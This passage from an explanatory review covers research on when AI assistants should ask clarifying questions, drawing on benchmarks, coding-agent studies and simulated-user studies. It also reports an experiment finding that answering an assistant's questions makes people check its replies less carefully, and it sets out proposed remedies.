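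The trade-off is avoidable. Google's Gemma 2 model, trained in the same way, asked about 81% of ambiguous requests but only 3% of clear ones, with an answer score of 0.774. For most uses, this version is probably better than the one with the highest score.

Keeping the scoring model frozen was important. When the model being trained also scored its own questions, its answer score fell to 0.607, and it asked clarifying questions for only 23% of ambiguous requests. Li and colleagues think this happened because the standard for a good question kept shifting as the model changed.

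GPT-4o played the user in the main experiments. It knew what the user meant, but Li and colleagues told it never to mention figures and to give only the one detail the model asked about. If a question was vague, it had to ask the model to be more specific. This rule makes general questions less useful than they would be with real people, who might well answer a request for more context with "I need the 2019 figure." The rule may partly explain the very low score for always asking first.

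The simulated user also has to be reliable. When a small 3-billion-parameter model played the user during training, the answer score fell to 0.677, and the trained model asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests. Li and colleagues checked eight of this simulator's replies by hand, and only one matched the user's intended meaning. A model trained with such a user learns that asking rarely helps. Real people are less reliable than GPT-4o in this role, but nobody has tested how that would affect CIGAsk.

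Li and colleagues also report that CIGAsk doesn't over-ask on unfamiliar material. It asked clarifying questions for only 9.4% of requests in NQ Open, the collection of Google searches that AmbigQA's questions come from. But according to Zhang and colleagues, AmbigQA's annotators found about 56% of that collection ambiguous. If so, CIGAsk may well have asked too little there.

### What OpenAI tells its models to do

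The Model Spec is OpenAI's published set of rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which accompanied the first version in 2024, lists "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the default behaviours. By February 2025, the guideline had become "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on that version. Under the new wording, a model can also state its assumptions and answer, rather than only ask or silently guess.

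The experiments in this section mostly don't test whether a model can state its assumption and then answer. CIGAsk's instructions tell the model to give the answer without an explanation, and Zhang and colleagues' models produce a few words at most. Neither method can teach a model to say "I'm assuming you mean 2019" before it gives a figure.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* treats misunderstanding as a safety risk. Its example is an assistant that deletes all of a user's files after being told to "clean up my desktop". To avoid such mistakes, a model should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". This approach takes the stakes into account, while RegretBench and CIGAsk treat every wrong answer as equally bad. But "as appropriate" leaves the model to judge how much certainty is enough, and OpenAI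 says its models don't yet fully follow the document.

Assistants that act for the user have stricter rules. OpenAI added two principles for them in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. An assistant should act only within limits the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, including limits on cost. It should also prefer actions it can undo, and tell the user about those it can't. An assistant that moves files to a folder instead of deleting them can ask fewer questions, because a wrong guess does less harm.

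OpenAI last updated the Model Spec on August 18, 2026. The summary of changes mentions false premises in users' requests and the limits of what a model can do, but it lists no change to the rules on clarifying questions.

OpenAI has also tried to reduce the need for questions. In March 2026, it introduced GPT-5.4 Thinking, which can show its plan at the start of a task so that the user can redirect it while it works. OpenAI promoted the model as needing "less back and forth". A visible plan works much like a stated assumption, in that the user has to notice a mistake to correct it.

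## Preference interviews and coding tasks: whether the finished work fits better

To test whether a result fits what someone wanted, researchers need a record of that person's wishes that the assistant hasn't seen. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) created this record by asking people to judge new cases after an AI had interviewed them. In coding studies, researchers run the finished program against hidden tests.

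Even a clear improvement on such a measure may not be due to the question. The user could have included the same information in a longer first request. A simulated user that has already read the answer may also give better replies than a real person would.

### Five-minute interviews

Li, Tamkin and colleagues had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes about one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Depending on the group, GPT-4 asked yes/no questions, asked open questions or made up examples for people to judge. Other groups wrote a short paragraph about their preferences instead. The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of subject and method.

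Everyone then judged a set of new cases, such as particular articles or email addresses. GPT-4 read the interview or the paragraph and estimated the probability that the person would say yes to each. Its score was the probability it had given to the person's actual answer, so a prediction of 80% for yes scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no.

The interviews beat the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, and in 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded learning quickly. Yes/no questions did better than paragraphs on all three subjects, although the groups were too small to be sure of this for the moral subject. People found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing, and often less so. The exact scores no longer matter much because GPT-4 is long out of date, but few studies since have compared an interview with prompts that people wrote themselves.

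On email addresses, the paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information about the person. This may be chance, but some people had described rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". A longer prompt from this person might well have repeated the mistake, while a question about a specific address could have exposed it. This is the study's best evidence that a question can reveal something a fuller prompt can't.

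The overall result is harder to interpret because the researchers didn't match the interviews and paragraphs for length. A five-minute conversation probably contains more information than a short paragraph. But people could answer the yes/no questions in a word, so much of the useful detail must have come from the questions. A fixed list of good questions might have worked equally well.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues also checked whether the interviews had changed people's preferences. For each test case, about the same share of people said yes after talking to GPT-4 as after writing a paragraph. This is mildly reassuring if the worry is that GPT-4's questions swayed people. But with groups this small, the comparison could easily miss a modest shift, and it would also miss opposite shifts that cancelled out.

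### Longer interviews and fixed questions

Some later work on preference interviews, such as *TO-GATE* (2025), used language models in place of people. A much larger study with real people is Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, whose current version uses Claude Opus 5.5 to make the predictions. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each, using a fixed set of questions and its own follow-ups. They also wrote a brief paragraph about themselves and filled in surveys. Claude then tried to predict their answers to 150 other survey questions:

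| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Answers to fixed surveys | 69.3% |
| AI interview | 69.4% |
| Surveys and interview | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

With the paragraph, Claude predicted people's answers hardly better than by guessing the most common answer. With the interview, its accuracy was halfway between that baseline and people's consistency in their own answers. But the fixed surveys worked just as well as the interview without any follow-up questions, so most of the gain over the paragraph seems to come from having much more information. The surveys did have a small advantage, because they included other questions from the same questionnaire as the ones Claude had to predict.

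In economic games, where people's choices affected how much money they received, predictions based on both the surveys and the interview were no better than those based on demographic details.

Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, compared tailored follow-up questions with fixed ones. An AI interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, and they then chose what to do in 25 dilemmas. GPT-5 correctly predicted 40.0% of their answers from the full transcripts, while picking the other participants' most common answer was correct 40.7% of the time. For 26 of the participants, the researchers also replaced the AI's tailored follow-ups with four that were the same for everyone. Accuracy was 40.2% with the tailored questions and 39.4% with the fixed ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

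The problem seems to have been the interviewer's questions, which covered ten broad psychological topics. When another AI model examined GPT-5's mistakes, it found that in 85% of them the transcript contained no evidence favouring the person's choice over the alternatives. In the GPT-4 study, by contrast, people discussed stealing bread before judging cases of it. An assistant that needs to know whether a traveller would accept a long layover should probably ask about layovers rather than how adventurous the traveller is.

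Su and colleagues also cite a preregistered experiment in which tailored interviews predicted people's marketing ratings no better than fixed questionnaires. In another study they cite, tailored questions had an advantage only when the interviewer could ask very few. Assistants can usually ask very few questions, so these results don't rule out a benefit from choosing each question based on the last answer.

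### Coding tasks with the details removed

Software makes it easy to check whether finished work meets a hard constraint, because a program either passes a test or fails it. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started with 500 detailed bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. GPT-4o summarized each one too vaguely for a coding agent to solve the issue. Six AI models then tried to write the code given the full report, only the summary, or the summary and a user they could question. GPT-4o played the user and had the full report.

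Asking questions raised every model's success rate, by as much as 74% compared with the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 then succeeded 89% as often as it did with the full report. The figure was up to 80% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, 59% for DeepSeek-V2 and 54% for Llama 3.1.

These figures compare performance after asking questions with performance on full reports. They don't measure the share of lost performance that asking recovered, although Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe the 80% that way in one place. Suppose an agent solves 50 tasks out of 100 with full reports, 30 with summaries and 40 after asking questions. It has reached 80% of its full performance but recovered only half of what it had lost. The exact figures for Sonnet 4 are uncertain because the paper gives its success rate after asking as 42% in one passage, but a breakdown by type of question implies about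 62%.

Some of the gain came from information that a real user might not have. The simulated user knew which files needed changing and would name them if asked. DeepSeek solved 13% of tasks when it got this information. When it didn't, it solved 5%, fewer than with the summary alone. Sonnet 3.5 also solved more tasks with file locations (60% compared with 38%), but it asked for them in only 9% of tasks, so most of its success came from other answers.

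The Claude Sonnet models usually looked through the existing code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. They asked roughly four questions per task, while Qwen 3 Coder asked six and learned only slightly more. DeepSeek often asked about technical details that the user couldn't supply. It seems an assistant should check what it can find out for itself before asking, which also spares the user some effort.

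### Telling complete requests from incomplete ones

In the main experiment, the researchers told the agents that details were missing and that they should ask. In a second experiment, they gave each agent either the full report or the summary and let it decide. They also varied the instructions, from permission to ask about anything unclear to a warning that success depended on asking. The table shows how often each model asked:

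| Model | Vague summary, mild instructions | Full report, mild instructions | Vague summary, strong instructions | Full report, strong instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

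Under the stronger instructions, only Sonnet 4 both asked more often when it should and less often when it shouldn't. Llama asked about complete reports as often as vague ones, so its questions didn't indicate that anything was missing. Qwen never asked, though it was one of the better models at coding.

All these models are now old, and newer ones may do much better. But the test was also easier than real work. The summaries lacked most of the code and error messages that people tend to include even in vaguer reports, so an agent could have recognised many of the summaries by style alone.

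### Asking compared with a fuller first prompt

Every model in this study did significantly better with the full report than with the summary and questions. If a user already has the details, it is better to include them at the start than to wait for the assistant to ask.

A more recent comparison led to the same conclusion. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. An AI agent received an incomplete request for new software, questioned a simulated client for as long as it liked, and then had to write the program without further help. A task counted as a success only if the program passed every test. For two models, the researchers also tried no questions at all and a complete list of requirements at the start:

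| | No questions | Questions before coding | Complete requirements at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered 62% of the lost performance for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate of the nine models that asked questions, at 67%, but the researchers didn't test it with complete requirements. So we don't know how much the strongest models would gain from complete requirements.

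The improvement over asking nothing is probably inflated. The tests run each program in a specific way, with specific inputs and outputs, and the agent had to get some of these details from the client. An agent that didn't ask could therefore fail the tests with a program that would satisfy a real client. The gap between asking and having complete requirements is more informative, because in both cases the agent could know what the tests required.

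An agent that has to ask for missing details can do worse than one given a complete prompt, either because it doesn't ask about something or because it misunderstands the reply. Li, Wang and colleagues tested understanding separately by asking each agent questions about what the client wanted. Depending on the model, agents were wrong about 3% to 6% of the requirements that the initial request had left out but the client had then fully explained.

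Language models also tend to use information less well when it arrives in pieces. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) split complete instructions into fragments and revealed no more than one per turn. Models that went wrong early often failed to recover. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, report that even leading models have this problem, but they trained several small ones to reach 92% to 100% of their performance with a single prompt. Until such training is common, an assistant might do better to combine the request and the user's replies into one brief before it starts work.

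People can't always write a complete first prompt, however, because they often don't know all their requirements at the start. In the Upwork conversations where clients added requirements later, an average of 69% of those requirements came up in the first quarter of the conversation. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 coding sessions in which developers rarely specified a task upfront and instead refined their requests as they went. The results with complete requirements are therefore best treated as an upper limit. A short form for the most important details might achieve part of the gain without a conversation.

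### Finding the questions that change the program

An agent also can't ask about every missing detail, so it needs a way to identify the ones that matter. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, apply the idea behind the value of information to code: a question is worth asking only if different answers would lead to different programs. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model lists possible questions and writes two plausible answers to each.
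2. It drops questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers.
3. It writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs.
4. It keeps the question if the two groups of programs consistently give different results on at least one input.

If a user asks for a program that sorts names, for example, one possible question is whether capital letters should come first. Running a program written for each answer on "anna" and "Bob" would show that the answer matters. Writing three programs per answer reduces the chance of a bug in one of them being mistaken for a real difference.

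The agent then asks up to five of the remaining questions, skipping any that earlier replies have settled. Across four models, 45% of its questions matched the benchmark's list of necessary questions, and it asked 38% of those on the list. When the model used its own judgment, with a simple instruction to ask when needed, the figures were 42% and 19%. So the method asked twice as many of the necessary questions without asking a larger share of unnecessary ones. But these scores measure the questions, not the finished programs, so they can't show that the programs fitted users' needs better.

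### Simulated clients and real people

The simulated client in the Upwork study had read the complete requirements, and a second AI checked each of its replies for accuracy and completeness before the coding agent saw it. The tests are separate from the client, so the simulation can't make a bad program look good. But few human clients are so reliable, so the study may overstate how useful asking would be with a busy or uncertain person.

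*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative than the people, gave more information upfront, objected less when things went wrong, and tended to give higher ratings.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user. Compared with real people, simulated users made agents look better on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones, so subtracting the same amount from every result would not correct the error. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) found that three sets of tests for simulators all failed to detect when a simulated user favoured a particular agent.

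### CollabLLM in simulation and with people

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) tested their assistant on simulated and real users. They trained a small Llama model to consider how a conversation might continue. For each possible reply, the training method simulated the next few turns and rewarded the reply if those turns led to a good result without too much text. The researchers compared the trained model with the original and with a version they had only instructed to ask questions.

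These are the results with GPT-4o-mini as the user:

| | Original model | Instructed to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target document (out of 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that passed the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% over the better alternative. In coding, the gain was two more working programs per hundred. In the writing task, the simulated user could also see the article the assistant was supposed to produce. Someone writing a blog post has no finished version to compare with each draft, so they couldn't guide the assistant as precisely.

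In the human study, 201 people wrote a blog post, a piece of fiction or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, then rated their document from 1 to 10. Of those who used CollabLLM, 57% rated their document 9 or higher, compared with 39% for the original model. The paper's headline figure, a 17.6% increase in user satisfaction, appears to be the difference between these two shares in percentage points.

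People also finished 10.4% faster with CollabLLM than with the original model and 15.6% faster than with the version instructed to ask questions, so the instructed version was about 6% slower than the original. One of its users complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over." Simply telling a model to ask more questions can evidently waste people's time.

The writers' own ratings are reasonable evidence of fit, since nobody else knows what they had in mind. But satisfied people may not notice what is missing, especially if answering questions makes them check the result less carefully. Training also led CollabLLM to offer suggestions and help people focus on one part of a story at a time, so its questions may account for only some of the improvement.

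The study also can't show whether asking questions was better than starting with a fuller prompt. Before the conversation, participants wrote notes on at least six questions about their document, such as who the detective was or what crime needed solving. These notes would have made a good prompt, but the researchers asked people not to paste them all in at once. They also required at least eight exchanges with the assistant, so participants had no chance to get a good draft from a single detailed message.

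### Preferring the questions

In *Curiosity by Design*, Darji and Lutellier (2025) tested a coding assistant they had trained to ask about vague requests. Ten computing students compared its questions with those of the untrained model, on 100 requests in total. The students preferred the trained model's questions 68% of the time for precision and focus, but only 45% of the time for how well they suited the programming task. The students judged only the questions and never used the resulting code.

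In a second study, ten students read 50 pairs of conversations that included the finished answers. For precision and focus, they preferred the answer that followed a question 82% of the time, and they judged it more correct 66% of the time. This seems much closer to a test of fit, but the assistant that didn't ask a question had only the vague request and had to guess the rest. A user who included the same details in the request might have got an equally good answer without a question.

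In one example, the request was a piece of code with a note to fetch a user's data. The untrained model explained what the code was for instead of completing it. The trained model asked what data to return and, when the user specified a name, an email address and an ID, wrote the code. That was a better result, but the untrained model might have done as well if the request had been "Complete this function so that it returns the name, email and ID."

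One language model invented the study's coding requests, and another answered the clarifying questions about them. Darji and Lutellier acknowledge that the answering model might not have known the real intent behind a request, but these requests had no real intent behind them because nobody had wanted the code. The students could judge whether an answer was clear and plausible, and whether it matched the simulated reply, but not whether it gave a developer what they needed.

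On Darji and Lutellier's hardware, the assistant took an average of 133 seconds to write its questions for each request. A developer with a clear request would have waited over two minutes for questions they didn't need, although Darji and Lutellier describe unnecessary questions as a minor burden.

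## Everyday decisions: how being asked changes what people check

Even when a clarifying question leads to a reply that suits the user better, the reply may still contain a mistake that the user has to notice. Zheng and colleagues planted mistakes in an assistant's replies to test whether answering questions first affected how carefully people checked the replies.

### A smart lock that arrives too late

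The 180 participants each worked through three everyday decisions from a set of six: buying earbuds, buying a car, buying a smart lock, renting an apartment, planning a night in New York, and booking a dinner for friends. Each decision had three parts, each with a hard constraint and a preference that the task left open.

In the smart-lock task, the lock had to have a keypad, be in place within a week, and let a neighbor in for eleven daily visits to look after a cat. These constraints stayed on the screen throughout. The installation preference was whether to fit the lock yourself, and deal with the door if it sticks, or pay someone to do it.

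Half the participants sent a ready-made request and got a reply about ten seconds later. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, then also waited about ten seconds. Each reply had three paragraphs, about 200 words in total, which the researchers had prepared in advance. For people who answered questions, two paragraphs followed their choices and the third was based on a randomly chosen option. For everyone else, all three were based on random options.

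Everyone saw one correct reply and two that each broke one hard constraint. The faulty installation paragraph let the user fit the lock themselves, but included a two-week wait for the mounting bracket. In other tasks, one faulty reply recommended noise-cancelling earbuds to a cyclist who needed to hear traffic, and another recommended a hotel that cost $384 a night including its compulsory fee, when the user's limit was $360.

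Each mistake was a recommendation that broke a constraint, so people could find it by comparing the reply with the list of constraints. Opening the sources wouldn't have revealed it, because the reply described them accurately. Zheng and colleagues chose this type of mistake after a pilot study with 21 people, in which six noticed a broken constraint but only one noticed a factual error.

### What improved and what people checked less

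The questions largely worked as intended. On a seven-point scale, people who answered them rated the assistant 5.4 for understanding what mattered to them, compared with 4.9 in the other group. Satisfaction was 5.3, compared with 4.9. They also asked for a change of preference after 11% of replies, compared with 19%, so the questions seem to have saved some people from correcting the assistant afterwards. Few people found the questions a burden to answer.

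But people who answered questions also spent less time on the reply and accepted more of what it recommended:

| | No questions | Two questions | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time reviewing the reply | 80.7 s | 55.0 s | Yes |
| Time deciding what to change | 81.0 s | 60.4 s | Yes |
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Accepted a faulty reply unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
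| Left the faulty paragraph unchanged | 57% | 66% | No |
| Described the mistake in a written request | 38% | 30% | No |

They also spent less time on correct replies, so the time the other group spent writing about mistakes doesn't fully explain the difference. They felt less need to double-check the assistant's replies, rating that need 5.1 out of 7 compared with 5.7.

The groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the assistant (measured with a standard questionnaire), how much mental effort they spent evaluating a reply, or how often they opened the sources. Yet 81% of those who had answered the assistant's questions agreed at least slightly that being asked made them trust the final reply more. A company that measured only general trust could miss the change in how people used the replies.

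### Accepting more replies without clearly missing more mistakes

The most worrying result is the rise in accepted faulty replies from 39% to 52%. The share of people who overlooked the mistake didn't necessarily rise by the same 13 percentage points, because some people in the group without questions rejected a faulty reply for another reason, such as wanting a different hotel, and never mentioned the broken constraint.

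Without questions, people left the faulty paragraph alone in 57% of faulty replies. They accepted the whole reply in 39% and asked for a change elsewhere in the other 18%. With questions, they left the faulty paragraph alone but asked for a change elsewhere in 14% of faulty replies. So about 4 of the 13 percentage points come from people having fewer changes to request elsewhere, which is partly a benefit of asking.

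The other 9 points concern the faulty paragraph itself, but both that difference and the drop in how often people described the mistake could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that questions made people more willing to accept replies, but weaker evidence that they made people worse at finding mistakes overall.

People also told correct replies from faulty ones about as well with questions as without. Without questions, they accepted correct replies 22 percentage points more often than faulty ones, and with questions the gap was 24 points. They seem to have become more willing to accept both kinds of reply.

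That could be a good trade if mistakes are rare. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) points out that relying too little on an AI system can be as harmful as relying on it too much. If 50 of 1,000 replies were faulty, then at this experiment's acceptance rates people would accept about 140 more correct replies and six or seven more faulty ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the stakes, since the wrong earbuds are easier to return than the wrong car. The rates may also differ when mistakes are rare, because people would have less reason to look for them.

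### Mistakes in the matters people had discussed

Among people who answered questions, the location of the mistake made a large difference. In the smart-lock task, for example, the assistant might have asked about installation and the neighbor's access but not about the lock itself. The two-week delay would then involve a topic they had discussed, while a missing keypad would involve one they hadn't.

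| | No questions | Questions, mistake in a part not discussed | Questions, mistake in a part discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the faulty reply unchanged | 39% | 43% | 60% |
| Left the faulty paragraph unchanged | 57% | 59% | 72% |
| Described the mistake in a written request | 38% | 37% | 23% |
| Said afterwards that they had noticed it | 50% | 43% | 37% |

People who had answered questions described the mistake about as often as those who had answered none when it was in a part the questions hadn't covered, but much less often when it was in a part they had discussed. The difference between the last two columns is statistically significant in every row except the last.

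This is stronger evidence of reduced checking than the comparison between the two groups, because it compares how the same people responded to both kinds of mistake. The researchers also planted 18 different mistakes and used each equally often in both positions, so differences in how hard the mistakes were to spot can't explain the result.

People who answered a question about installation may have looked in the reply for the option they had chosen and then moved on. One might have expected the opposite, that answering would make them pay more attention to everything the reply said about installation, including the delivery date.

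Some people kept mistakes they said they had noticed. At the end, the researchers explained each mistake and asked people whether they had noticed it. Those who said yes had left the faulty paragraph unchanged 24% of the time. Those who said they had only suspected a problem had left it unchanged 90% of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing. These answers depend on memory, and some people may have said they noticed a mistake only because they had just been told about it. But if the answers are roughly right, helping people act on a vague suspicion could matter as much as helping them spot mistakes.

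### Why people might check less

Zheng and colleagues offer two main explanations. The first is that a matter feels settled once people have discussed it. In ordinary conversation, people ask and answer questions until they are satisfied that they understand each other well enough to continue, which linguists call grounding. Someone who has told the assistant that they want to fit the lock themselves may feel that installation has been dealt with, even though the conversation settled only who would fit the lock, not the deadline.

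The second explanation is that people check a personalised reply less closely. When a reply recommends fitting the lock yourself, as you wanted, it looks as if someone has thought about your needs. You would have more reason to read closely, and might notice the mistake, if it recommended the option you didn't want.

The experiment can't separate these explanations because whenever people answered a question, the reply followed their answer, and when they didn't, it followed a random option. Some of the random options must have matched what people wanted, but the researchers hadn't asked them what they wanted, so they couldn't compare the replies that matched with those that didn't.

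Zheng and colleagues think both explanations are probably right. They suggest that personalisation explains much of why people accepted mistakes in the parts they had discussed, while the sense that the matter was settled explains why they spent less time on the whole reply. People who answered questions also reported fewer requirements to keep track of, which fits the first explanation better. Familiarity may also have contributed, since these people had already thought about two of the three parts and could probably read about them faster.

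People may check less after being asked questions because answering makes them feel the matter is settled, or because the replies are personalised. A further experiment could separate these two main explanations. One group would answer questions but get replies that ignored their answers, and another would get replies based on preferences they had given days earlier. The first group should check less if feeling settled matters, and the second group should if personalisation does.

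*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about personalisation without clarifying questions. In the study, 992 people filled in a survey about themselves, then discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot used the survey answers, another's remembered earlier conversations, and a third's did neither.

On the last day, people judged which of an AI's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object were possible. Those with a personalised chatbot did not accept significantly more impossible suggestions than the others. Those whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but this finding was exploratory and needs to be replicated.

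This is only weak evidence against the idea that personalisation alone makes people careless, because the household object had nothing to do with what people had told the chatbot. In the smart-lock task, the mistake was right next to the option the person had just chosen, where personalisation would be most likely to distract them.

### Studies that seem to disagree

Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, found that clarifying questions made people more engaged. Their 130 participants asked two chatbots about their own health concerns. One was the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other was a version trained to ask about people's circumstances. Participants found the second more helpful and better tailored to their situation, and their conversations with it were longer (4.5 turns compared with 3.7).

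Longer conversations don't necessarily mean more checking, because answering a question takes a turn. The extra length came from conversations about the causes of symptoms, where the chatbot had the most to ask. People more often asked the ordinary chatbot to expand on something it had said. This is consistent with the drop in follow-up requests that Zheng and colleagues found. However, Sayres and colleagues didn't plant mistakes for people to catch, and they also changed the screen layout, so the questions may not account for all the difference.

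Two studies disagree more directly about effort and trust. *Ask Before or After?* (Jung and colleagues, 2026), which Zheng and colleagues cite, found that clarifying questions can increase people's trust and confidence but also require more mental effort. In Zheng and colleagues' own experiment, confidence in using the reply rose from 61 to 68 out of 100, but trust and mental effort didn't change significantly. The two studies may have measured effort at different points. Zheng and colleagues asked how demanding it was to evaluate the reply, which leaves out the work of answering the questions.

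*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) also suggests that people can be satisfied with poor recommendations after a conversation about their preferences. In the study, a language model asked about these preferences and then gave investment advice. People seemed insensitive to the quality of the advice and preferred an extroverted advisor, even though it gave worse advice. That comparison was between personalities, so it doesn't show that being asked questions made people less critical.

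### How far the results apply

Participants in the smart-lock experiment faced no real consequences if they chose a lock that would arrive late. They received £3 and were promised a £0.20 bonus for careful answers, which the researchers paid to everyone who finished and passed the attention checks. People spending their own money would probably check more carefully. They would also be more likely to remember their own deadline than one a researcher had given them.

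On the other hand, the instructions told people to compare each reply with the requirements, which stayed on the screen. Few assistants provide either reminder. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) found that people in real conversations questioned or disputed 28.7% of the checkable claims and recommendations they responded to. The study couldn't determine whether people checked elsewhere or left, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the experiment. It suggests that people don't automatically check replies outside the laboratory either.

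People were also always asked two questions with two options each, and had to answer both before they saw a reply. Other formats may have weaker effects. In an earlier study by Sayres and colleagues, only one person in ten directly answered a chatbot's questions when they came in the middle or at the end of long replies. Some people didn't notice the questions, and one took them to be rhetorical. People who ignore a question are unlikely to feel that it has settled anything.

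Zheng and colleagues tested only one type of mistake, and the effect may differ for others. Factual errors were so hard to spot in the pilot that questions could hardly have made people worse at finding them. Being asked a question might make it easier to spot a reply that contradicts the person's answer, such as one that arranges a fitter for someone who wanted to install the lock themselves.

Finally, the experiment kept the number of mistakes the same with and without questions. In practice, questions might prevent some mistakes, as several of the coding experiments suggest. But if people accept 39% of faulty replies without questions and 52% with them, questions would need to prevent about a quarter of faulty replies to keep the number accepted from rising. Questions about preferences may not prevent that many, since the user has already stated the constraints that the assistant goes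 on to break.

### Ways to keep people checking

Telling people to be careful probably won't be enough. In the smart-lock experiment, 143 of 180 participants said they always or often compared options and checked details when using AI. Yet even when the AI asked no questions, participants described only 38% of the mistakes. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people could describe times when they had supervised an AI less closely, but they hadn't always recognised it at the time.

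Zheng and colleagues proposed three remedies but didn't test them. The first is for the assistant to show which parts of its reply follow the user's preferences, which constraints it has checked and what it has assumed. They warn that simply marking a topic as "covered" could strengthen the impression that nothing is left to check.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested something similar with an AI agent that searches the web. Their interface marked each requirement of a task with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and listed any assumptions the agent had made. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged whether the agent's answers were correct, using this interface for some tasks and a standard display for others.

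| | Standard display | Requirements and assumptions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when they caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when they missed a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display helped people catch wrong answers faster, but accuracy improved by only two correct judgments out of 48. People also became more confident when they were wrong. This is understandable because the ticks were based on the agent's own reasoning, so the display could tick a requirement that the agent hadn't met.

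These results are uncertain because they come from only 12 people, but they are a good reason to be wary of ticks. Showing the facts side by side might be better, for instance "needed within 7 days" next to "bracket arrives in 14 days", so that people can see a conflict even if the assistant missed it.

Showing how the assistant reached its answer can have a similar drawback. In an earlier test by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who approved wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of 248 people using AI agents for tasks such as booking flights, also found that people easily misjudge how far to trust an agent when its plan seems plausible.

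The second remedy is for the system to check its own reply, especially the parts it asked the user about. This takes none of the user's time, and the system can already identify those parts. It would also help where people in the smart-lock experiment missed the most mistakes.

However, the check has to compare the right things. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) describes a program that compares the numbers in a user's request with the constraints the assistant lists in its reply. In one example, the program flags a reply that lists a minimum of five passengers when the user needs room for at least six. The program wouldn't catch the late smart lock if the reply listed the one-week deadline correctly and then recommended a lock that missed it.

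The program also allows a difference of up to 10%, which its designers describe as a rough rule for a prototype. A system should compare its recommendation with a hard constraint exactly, because the same tolerance would let it accept the $384 hotel, which is less than 7% over the limit.

The third remedy is to make people stop and think before they accept a reply. For example, an assistant that has asked about installation could later ask the user to check the proposed schedule against their deadline. Unlike a clarifying question, this question directs the user's attention to the reply.

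There is some evidence that asking people questions can help them judge an AI's suggestions. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), questions that prompted people to think about the suggestions made them more likely to follow correct ones and less likely to follow wrong ones, while written explanations made little difference. But earlier experiments cited by Zheng and colleagues found that people tend to dislike features that force them to deliberate, even when they rely less on bad advice as a result.

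An extra question after every reply would also add to the effort clarifying questions already require, and people might soon click through it. Zheng and colleagues recommend using such prompts only where more scrutiny would be valuable. For the smart lock, the assistant could ask about the delivery date just before the user places the order, when a mistake is still easy to correct.
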